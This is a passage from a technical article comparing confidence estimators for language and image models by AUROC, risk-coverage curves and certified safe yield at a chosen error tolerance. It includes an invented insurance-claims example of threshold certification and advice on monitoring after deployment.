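At a 5% tolerance, the three scores with nearly equal AUROCs had nearly equal yields, and the two with lower AUROCs had lower yields. At 10%, adding distance to the other two signals barely reduced the yield, although it lowered the AUROC by 0.042. The classifier's overall error rate is 7.1%, so a system could accept every image and still meet that tolerance, which leaves little room for a better ranking to increase the yield.

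Requiring a certificate made the scores differ more. If the system accepted 90% of the images, entropy would let through 281 errors and the three-signal score 286, both about 3% of the accepted images. Without a statistical bound, both would therefore have a safe yield of at least 90% at a 5% tolerance. The bound forces the system to use stricter thresholds, where the scores differ more. At 80% coverage, entropy would let through 98 errors and the three-signal score 171. All these results come from one training run on one dataset.

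A study of diffusion language models also found close agreement. These models start with hidden text and reveal it over several steps, usually beginning with the tokens they are most certain of. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, tested one with 8 billion parameters, LLaDA, on 400 arithmetic word problems in which they had swapped some of the letters. It answered 37.2% of them correctly. They scored the same answers in several ways:

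| Score | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of typing errors in the question | 0.533 | 0.586 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| Probe of the answer's internal activations | 0.665 | 0.524 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 0.711 | 0.492 |
| Probe and agreement with one extra answer | 0.754 | 0.459 |
| Agreement with two extra answers | 0.771 | 0.445 |
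| Semantic entropy, ten extra answers | 0.791 | 0.425 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | 0.842 | 0.383 |

The estimators rank in the same order on both metrics. Performance at 50% coverage also improved with AUROC. Replacing the model's own confidence with the probe reduced the error rate among the accepted half from 57.5% to 49.5%.

Even where the metrics agree, the scores may not be good enough for strict use. At an accuracy of 37.2% and a tolerance of 20%, an estimator needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to guarantee a nonzero yield, and the best one here had 0.842.

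All eight scores are for the same answers, so differences in accuracy don't affect this comparison. Yadav and colleagues also trained the model to handle typing errors better, which raised its accuracy to 40.5%. The trained model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.637 and an AURC of 0.478. Agreement with one extra answer from the original model had a better AUROC, 0.711, but a worse AURC, 0.492, because the original model made more mistakes.

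Metrics that depend on the scores' numerical values produced a different ranking. The typing-error detector had the best ECE in the comparison, 0.012, but the worst AUROC. The model's own confidence was above 0.95 for 99.2% of its wrong answers. Temperature scaling reduced that share to 0.4% without changing the AUROC.

### How large a difference in AUROC has to be

Phillips and colleagues tested four language models on three sets of questions: TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions (MedicalQA). Each combination of model and dataset had 1,000 questions, with about 150 for testing. They took three entropy-based scores and added a correctness probe to each, which gives 36 comparisons of a score with and without the probe. Their published figures show how often the other metrics moved in the same direction as AUROC:

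| Change in AUROC | Comparisons | E-AURC changed in the same direction | TCE changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.03 | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Less than 0.03 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

When the AUROC changed by 0.03 or more, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC) always agreed with it. For smaller changes, it agreed in only 9 of 14 comparisons, not much better than chance. The comparisons are not independent because they share questions and models, and a different set of studies could give a cut-off other than 0.03.

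Target calibration error (TCE), which compares the error rates a system achieves with the ones it aimed for, agreed with AUROC less often, even when AUROC changed a lot. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy had many ties at zero, the probe raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 and halved E-AURC. But TCE rose from 0.045 to 0.077, so a threshold chosen on one sample was less reliable on the next.

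The probe had the opposite effect on Ministral 8B with biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores had the "risk floor" described earlier. Adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114 and the TCE from 0.071 to 0.061. A team that compared only AUROCs would have rejected the probe even though it made low error rates easier to reach. However, the standard error of each AUROC was almost 0.04, so the drop in AUROC could be due to chance.

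Adding the probe to semantic entropy gave mixed results. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it improved the AUROC in five, the E-AURC in seven and the TCE in five. It made all three much worse for Ministral 8B on medical exam questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. The probe helped more often when Phillips and colleagues added it to the two weaker entropy-based scores.

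Seifi and colleagues' results allow a more direct test, because they report yield at a 20% tolerance. When AUROC and yield are averaged over all their models and benchmarks, 57 pairs of the 12 estimators have different AUROCs. In 55 of these pairs, the estimator with the higher AUROC also had the higher yield, and in the two exceptions the AUROCs differed by only 0.01. But estimators with equal AUROCs could have quite different yields, as with three that had an AUROC of 0.60 and yields of 17%, 22% and 28%.

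Averages over 12 models may hide disagreements within a single model. For each model, Seifi and colleagues also give results for three estimators: token entropy, P(True) and kernel language entropy, a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between samples instead of separate groups. Of the 36 possible comparisons, AUROC and yield agreed in 28, one of them was tied in seven, and they disagreed in one. The size of the AUROC difference was a poor guide to the size of the yield difference:

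| Model | Estimators compared | Difference in AUROC | Difference in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B | Kernel language entropy minus token entropy | 0.08 | 3 points |
| InternVL2 26B | Kernel language entropy minus token entropy | 0.05 | 16 points |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Kernel language entropy minus token entropy | 0.06 | 19 points |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | P(True) minus token entropy | 0.00 | 11 points |
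| Qwen3-VL 2B | Kernel language entropy minus P(True) | 0.07 | −4 points |

The reversal in the last row could be due to chance, because the yields varied by up to five points between runs. Even so, a large difference in AUROC does not guarantee a higher yield. The "UNKNOWN" step raised the AUROC by 0.05 but did not raise the yield, and the mammography product with the lower yield had the higher AUROC, by 0.046.

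### Why estimators often keep the same order

A simple model of the scores helps explain both the agreements and the exceptions. Suppose the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then depends only on the distance between the curves' centres. Increasing that distance raises the whole ROC curve, so the estimator with the higher AUROC has at least as high a yield at every tolerance.

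If the curves differ in width, the ROC curves of two estimators can cross. The table shows three cases for a model with an accuracy of 60% and a tolerance of 10%:

| AUROC | Width of the curve for wrong answers, relative to right ones | Safe yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Equal | 24% |
| 0.75 | Equal | 11% |
| 0.80 | 1.5 times as wide | 0% |

When the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, more of them are very low, which raises the AUROC. But more are also very high, which rules out a strict threshold. An estimator like this can do worse on safe-yield metrics than one whose AUROC is 0.05 lower.

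AUROC is therefore a better guide when the estimators are variants of one method, such as agreement with one, two and ten extra answers, because their scores are more likely to have similar distributions. It is less reliable when the estimators use different kinds of information. In *ShiftGuard*, adding distance to the probability-based signals quadrupled the errors in the most confident half of the images but hardly changed the number of errors at 90% coverage.

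### Larger and commercial models

There is little evidence on whether these patterns hold for current frontier models. The language and vision-language models in these comparisons are all open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues explain that leading commercial models tend not to disclose token probabilities and that the leading open models were too large for their hardware. Methods that compare sampled answers would still work on commercial models. Among the studies described earlier, Sun and colleagues calculated yields for seven commercial models, and Estienne and colleagues compared metrics on two versions of Gemini 2.5, but neither study covers the newest systems.

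Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, because the best estimator can change with size. In Seifi and colleagues' study, the average AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.66 for 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion, while kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On Qwen3-VL 32B, P(True) had a higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.68) and a higher yield (61% against 45%). P(True) also needs far less computation, since kernel language entropy requires ten extra answers.

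Users may also tolerate fewer errors from a better model. A model that is right 95% of the time needs a ratio of u to v of 5.2 at a 1% tolerance, about the same as a model that is right 43% of the time needs at a 20% tolerance. So a few confident mistakes could still decide which estimator has the higher yield.

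## How to choose an estimator and what to report

A team that will accept answers above a threshold should compare estimators by their yields at the tolerances it might use, then test the winner on fresh labels. The order matters because results used to choose an estimator tend to overstate the winner's performance.

1. Fix the tolerance, the independent unit and the expected mix of cases.
2. Score the same answers with every estimator.
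3. Plot the risk-coverage curves.
4. Compare the yields over the chosen range of tolerances.
5. Certify a threshold for the winner, using labels that had no part in the choice.
6. Monitor the system in use, and certify again when the model or the cases change.

### Decisions to make before scoring

The people affected by the errors should help set the tolerance. The team also needs a range around it, such as 2% to 10% for a main tolerance of 5%, in case the tolerance changes later. The team should use the same independent unit, such as a patient or a customer, to split the labels, compute intervals and certify the threshold.

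The mix of cases can change the error rate among accepted answers as much as the choice of estimator does. Suppose a labelled set has equal numbers of routine and unusual cases, and a threshold accepts half of each. If 2% of the accepted routine answers and 12% of the accepted unusual ones are wrong, the overall error rate is 7%. In a deployment where 90% of cases are routine, it would be 3%. A team can correct for this by weighting the cases when it compares estimators. But the binomial bound assumes a simple random sample, so the labels for certification should come from a random sample of the cases the system will receive in deployment.

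Published rankings are a poor substitute for comparing estimators on the deployed model and task. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 estimators on four tasks with three open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared the AUROC rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. On average, τ was only 0.09 to 0.13 across different tasks with the same model, and 0.30 to 0.71 across different models on the same task.

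The comparison should include a trivial baseline such as answer length. Agnimo and colleagues found that when Llama 2 13B answered from supplied documents, length had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting unsupported statements, higher than any of the estimators. About 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

### Estimators that change the model

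Some confidence methods change the answers as well as the scores, for example by adding a term to the training loss, averaging several runs of a network or asking for a confidence score in the prompt. Each method then has its own set of wrong answers, so the AUROCs are no longer comparable. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method can raise its AUROC by making the model produce extra errors that are easy to detect.

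In an invented example, a model gives 800 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. At a 5% tolerance, the best threshold accepts 400 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, a yield of 42%. A new training method then turns 100 of the correct answers, spread evenly through the ranking, into wrong answers with very low scores, and changes nothing else.

The correct answers now outrank all 100 new errors, so the AUROC rises to (200 × 0.80 + 100 × 1)/300 = 0.87. But the old threshold accepts 350 correct answers and the same 21 wrong ones, an error rate of 5.7%. The system has to use a stricter threshold, so its yield falls below 37%. In a table that gave only the AUROCs, the new method would look like an improvement.

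Jaeger and colleagues found a real example in image classification. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than averaging the output probability over repeated runs with random units switched off. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better) and slightly better on CIFAR-10 (0.0052 against 0.0053).

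Some researchers recommend AURC as the main metric because it combines accuracy and ranking. Yield also combines them, at the tolerance the user has chosen. Neither metric shows whether an improvement came from accuracy or ranking, so a report should give accuracy next to yield. If accuracy rose but ranking did not improve, the team may do even better by keeping the new model and changing the estimator.

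### Reading the risk-coverage curves

Plotting all the curves on one graph, with a horizontal line at the tolerance, shows problems that can be missed in a table of yields. If a curve starts high, some of the estimator's most confident answers are wrong. Wide gaps between points come from tied scores. If two curves cross within the chosen range of tolerances, no single estimator is best for the whole range. If a curve is nearly flat near the tolerance, the yield is unstable, because a small change in the error rate moves the crossing point a long way.

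Some ties come from rounding in the software rather than from the estimator. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the highest probability to exactly 1 for 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images with one accurate classifier. The AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 in 64-bit arithmetic. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before converting the network's outputs to probabilities. A team should check for rounding ties before rejecting a probability score that takes little compute.

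### Comparing two yields

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference between two yields could vary from one sample to another:

1. Draw units at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many units as the original. Keep all the answers that belong to each unit.
2. Find both estimators' yields on this resample, choosing each threshold again from the start.
3. Record the difference between the two yields.
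4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Both estimators are tested on the same easy and hard cases within each resample, so part of the chance variation cancels out when they are compared. Choosing the thresholds again for each resample is essential, because fixed thresholds would leave out most of the uncertainty in the yield.

*ShiftGuard* used 2,000 paired resamples to compare AUROCs on its 10,000 test images. Adding distance to the other signals lowered AUROC by 0.042, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.049. The AUROCs of entropy and the highest probability differed by 0.0003, with an interval that included zero. These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation between training runs.

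Intervals for yields are usually much wider. The standard error of a yield is roughly:

standard error of the selective risk ÷ slope of the risk-coverage curve at the tolerance

Suppose a test set has 1,000 independent answers, and the selective risk rises from 4% at 25% coverage to 6% at 35% coverage, a slope of 0.2. At a 5% tolerance, the system accepts about 300 answers, and the standard error of their error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/300), or 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by the slope gives a standard error of about 6 points for the yield. The 95% interval for the yield runs from roughly 18% to 42%, and halving its width would take about four times as many labels.

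Yield can also drop to zero when the data are resampled. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers share the top score, two of those 40 are wrong, and every looser threshold has far too many errors. The yield at a 5% error tolerance is 4%. If the top-scoring group in a resample has three wrong answers, or two wrong and only 37 correct, its error rate exceeds 5% and no threshold qualifies. The yield is zero in about 45% of resamples. An average over the resamples would hide this, so a report should give the share with zero yield.

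When yields are this unstable, the number of errors at a fixed coverage is a steadier second measure, but it cannot replace the yield.

### Picking the best of many

The estimator with the highest yield on a sample usually leads partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, so its measured yield tends to be too high. Suppose ten estimators all have a true yield of 20%, and each measured yield has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten measured yields would average about 28%. This overestimate is smaller when the estimators score the same answers, because their errors are related, but it does not disappear. The yield to plan around is the one measured on fresh labels that were not used to choose the estimator.

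Comparing many pairs of estimators can also produce false findings. Seven estimators form 21 pairs, so even if none of them differed, about one of the 95% intervals for their differences would exclude zero by chance. *ConfTriage* (2026), a study of lung nodules, combines a paired bootstrap with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) leaves its intervals for AUROC differences uncorrected and describes them as exploratory.

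Pooling answers from several models can also make an estimator's advantage look more general than it is. Khanmohammadi and colleagues pooled the answers of five vision-language models and found that the probe BICR had a significantly higher AUROC than every other estimator on two of three datasets, with margins as small as 0.01. When they instead treated each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset as one observation, no estimator came first in more than five, and BICR was not significantly better than any other estimator after correction for multiple comparisons.

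A team that expects to change models should therefore look at the difference within each model. For example, *Operadic consistency* (2026) measures how much an extra signal improves a confidence score for each of 12 models separately, then reports the average improvement with a bootstrap interval.

### When the difference is unclear

The intervals for two estimators can overlap even when one estimator is clearly better, so the team should look at the interval for the paired difference. If that interval includes zero, the labels are not enough to decide between the estimators, and the team should choose on other grounds.

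The amount of computing each estimator needs is often the easiest thing to compare. Suppose sampling ten extra answers per question would raise the yield by 2 percentage points for a system that handles 50,000 questions a month. Each month, the system would generate 500,000 extra answers to save 1,000 reviews, or 500 answers per review saved. It would also respond more slowly unless it generated the samples in parallel. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system that decides when to send content moderation cases to people. They note that methods that use several samples are expensive at that scale, and rely instead on token probabilities and the model's own statements about its confidence.

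Estimators that need little computation may also rank answers in much the same way as those that need more. Agnimo and colleagues found that the probability of the whole answer had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with two scores that take more computation. One of those scores needs repeated samples, and the other needs a separate language model to compare meanings. The whole-answer probability was less consistent across tasks and models than either of them, though. A team with one stable task might reasonably choose it, while a team that changes its tasks often might accept the extra computation for more consistency.

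If every estimator has a yield near zero, the one that needs the fewest resources is usually good enough for ranking cases for review. On pathology questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that averaging the answers to several confidence prompts gave the best AURC, ahead of all four trained probes. They conclude that the probes were not worth the resources they required on those questions.

### A worked choice

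This example is invented. An insurer uses a model to sort 50,000 claims a month, each from a different customer. It will tolerate errors in 5% of the decisions that nobody checks. Staff label 2,000 randomly chosen claims and split them at random into two halves. The model is right 80% of the time, and both estimators score the same answers. The results on the first half are:

| | Token likelihood | Probe |
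|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Safe yield at 5% | 12% | 31% |
| 95% interval for the yield | 0% to 23% | 18% to 42% |

The two intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 19 points, with an interval of 4 to 33. The insurer chooses the probe despite its lower AUROC.

Before looking at the labels in the second half, the team fixes three thresholds for the probe and agrees to test them from the strictest to the loosest, stopping at the first failure. The loosest is the plug-in threshold from the first half. The exact binomial bound gives these results on the second half:

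| Threshold | Claims accepted | Wrong among them | Measured error | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | Pass |
| Middle | 220 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.1% | Pass |
| Plug-in | 310 | 15 | 4.8% | 7.4% | Fail |

The plug-in threshold's measured error rate is below 5%, but this is weak evidence that its true error rate is. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 310 would contain 15 or fewer errors 52% of the time. The threshold would have needed eight or fewer errors to pass. For the middle threshold, a true error rate of 5% would produce four or fewer errors in 220 only 1.3% of the time.

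The insurer deploys the middle threshold, which has a certified yield of 22%. That removes about 11,000 claims a month from the review queue and leaves 39,000. If a review takes three minutes, this saves 550 hours a month. At the measured error rate, about 200 of the accepted claims would be wrong each month, compared with 550 at the 5% limit.

The certificate limits the error rate but does not guarantee the workload. With a sample of 1,000 claims, the 95% interval for a coverage of 22% runs from 19.4% to 24.6%, or 9,700 to 12,300 claims a month. The team can narrow this interval without labels by counting how many of last month's claims score above the threshold.

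The plug-in threshold would have removed about 15,500 claims from the queue, so requiring the certificate adds roughly 4,500 reviews a month. A threshold between the last two might have passed, but the team cannot add one after seeing the results. To test one, it would need fresh labels or would have had to start with a finer list of thresholds.

If token likelihood had been chosen for its AUROC, it would have saved at most about 6,000 reviews at its measured yield of 12%. Even that would be hard to certify, because a threshold that accepts 120 of the 1,000 claims passes only if at most one of those 120 is wrong.

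### What to report

A short table is enough to let readers judge the choice. This one continues the invented example.

| Item | In the example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80%, with the same answers for both estimators | Mistaking a change in the model for a better estimator |
| AUROC | 0.82 and 0.79 | Overlooking the general ranking because of one favourable tolerance |
| Yield curve with intervals | 12% and 31% at a 5% tolerance, with the rest of the curve from 2% to 10% | A tolerance chosen to suit the winner, or a difference due to chance |
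| Certified yield | 22% at a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence | A threshold that met the limit by luck |
| Labels used | 1,000 to choose and 1,000 to certify | Using the same labels for both steps |
| Independent unit | Customer | A bound that is too tight because it counts related answers separately |
| Ties | Accepted together, with a minimum of 30 claims | A yield that no threshold can reach |
| Results by subgroup | Motor: 1 wrong out of 170 accepted; home: 3 wrong out of 50 | An unsafe group within a safe average |

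The certified yield needs to be reported with the target error rate, its upper bound and the error rate observed on separate test data. *ShiftGuard* reports these three rates separately. For entropy with 1,000 labelled images, they were 5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. If no threshold passes, it reports "not certified" and leaves the error rate undefined. *When should we trust the annotation?* also checks the observed error on held-out data, over a range of targets.

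Certified yields from different studies are hard to compare unless each study reports how many labels it used. In *ShiftGuard*, using 250 labels instead of 1,000 lowered the certified yield for entropy at a 5% target from 85% to 71%.

The subgroup results could change the insurer's decision. The upper bound on the error rate for home claims is 14.8%, far above the limit. If the team had planned separate tests for the two groups and allowed each a 2.5% chance of a false pass, motor claims would have passed and home claims would have failed. The insurer could then have accepted only motor claims, saving about 8,500 reviews a month instead of 11,000.

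Analyzing subgroups separately can also identify answers that the system could accept but a single threshold would reject. On the SLAKE medical images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the models identified the type of scan correctly 83% of the time, so the system could accept all of those answers at a 20% error tolerance. For questions about abnormalities, accuracy was 43% and the yield was zero. The thresholds were chosen on the same data used to calculate these figures, so each group would still need its own certificate.

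AUROC alone is enough when nobody is about to set a threshold, for example when a developer wants to drop the weakest of 40 estimators before paying for more labels, or to publish a general comparison for users with unknown tolerances. It is also enough for choosing between estimators when one ROC curve is clearly above the others everywhere. Once a system will act on accepted answers, the report also has to include the yield and the certificate.

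### Monitoring after deployment

Reviewers label the answers that the system defers, but nobody labels the ones it accepts. The labels collected in normal use therefore do not measure the error rate among accepted answers, which the certificate limits. A rise in errors among deferred answers may still be a warning.

The team can watch for some warning signs without labels by tracking the share of answers accepted, the distribution of scores and the mix of cases. If the insurer's acceptance rate suddenly rose from 22% to 30%, the team would have reason to investigate, whether or not the model had become worse.

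Calibrated scores also allow a direct estimate of the selective risk, namely the average of 1 − s over the accepted answers. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) use this principle in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* to estimate accuracy and several other metrics, with confidence intervals. They tested it on eight tabular datasets, in windows of 500 cases. On new cases from the original population, they report average errors of at most 0.4 percentage points in the accuracy estimates.

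The method can fail badly when the population changes. On one shifted dataset about students' answers, the true accuracy was 58.6% and the estimate was off by 31.6 points. The estimate must have been too high, at about 90%, because a two-way classifier is always at least 50% confident in its chosen answer. The calibration error had risen from 0.3% to 32%, which nobody could have measured without labels.

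*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on chest X-rays. One method subtracts any fall in average confidence from the accuracy measured earlier. Another sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the accuracy on those cases, then uses the share of new cases above it as the accuracy estimate. The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on images from the original source and about 5 points on images from other sources. An error of 5 points would make an estimate useless for checking a 5% tolerance.

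In a further test, Flühmann and colleagues added white bars to the images so that the classifier learned to associate the bars with disease. When they made misleading combinations of bars and disease status more common, the performance estimates fell along with the true performance but remained too high. All the methods also struggled when the share of patients with the disease changed. The researchers recommend monitoring for shifts in the data as well as estimating performance.

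No label-free method can reliably detect a change in which answers are correct for the same inputs. If the insurer changed its rules on water damage, the claims and scores might look exactly as before while many decisions became wrong. Kivimäki and colleagues explain that performance cannot be identified from unlabelled data after such a change. Label-free methods can also miss the confident mistakes that matter most for selective prediction, because they rely on the same scores that decide which answers to accept.

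The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted answers regularly. Suppose the insurer checks 200 accepted claims a month and investigates if at least eight are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 1.8%, this causes a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the check triggers an investigation in about 79% of months, and if it rises to 8%, in about 99%. Each claim takes three minutes to check, so the audit adds ten hours of work a month, a small part of the 550 hours saved.

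An alarm should lead the team to tighten the threshold or suspend automatic acceptance while it labels new cases.
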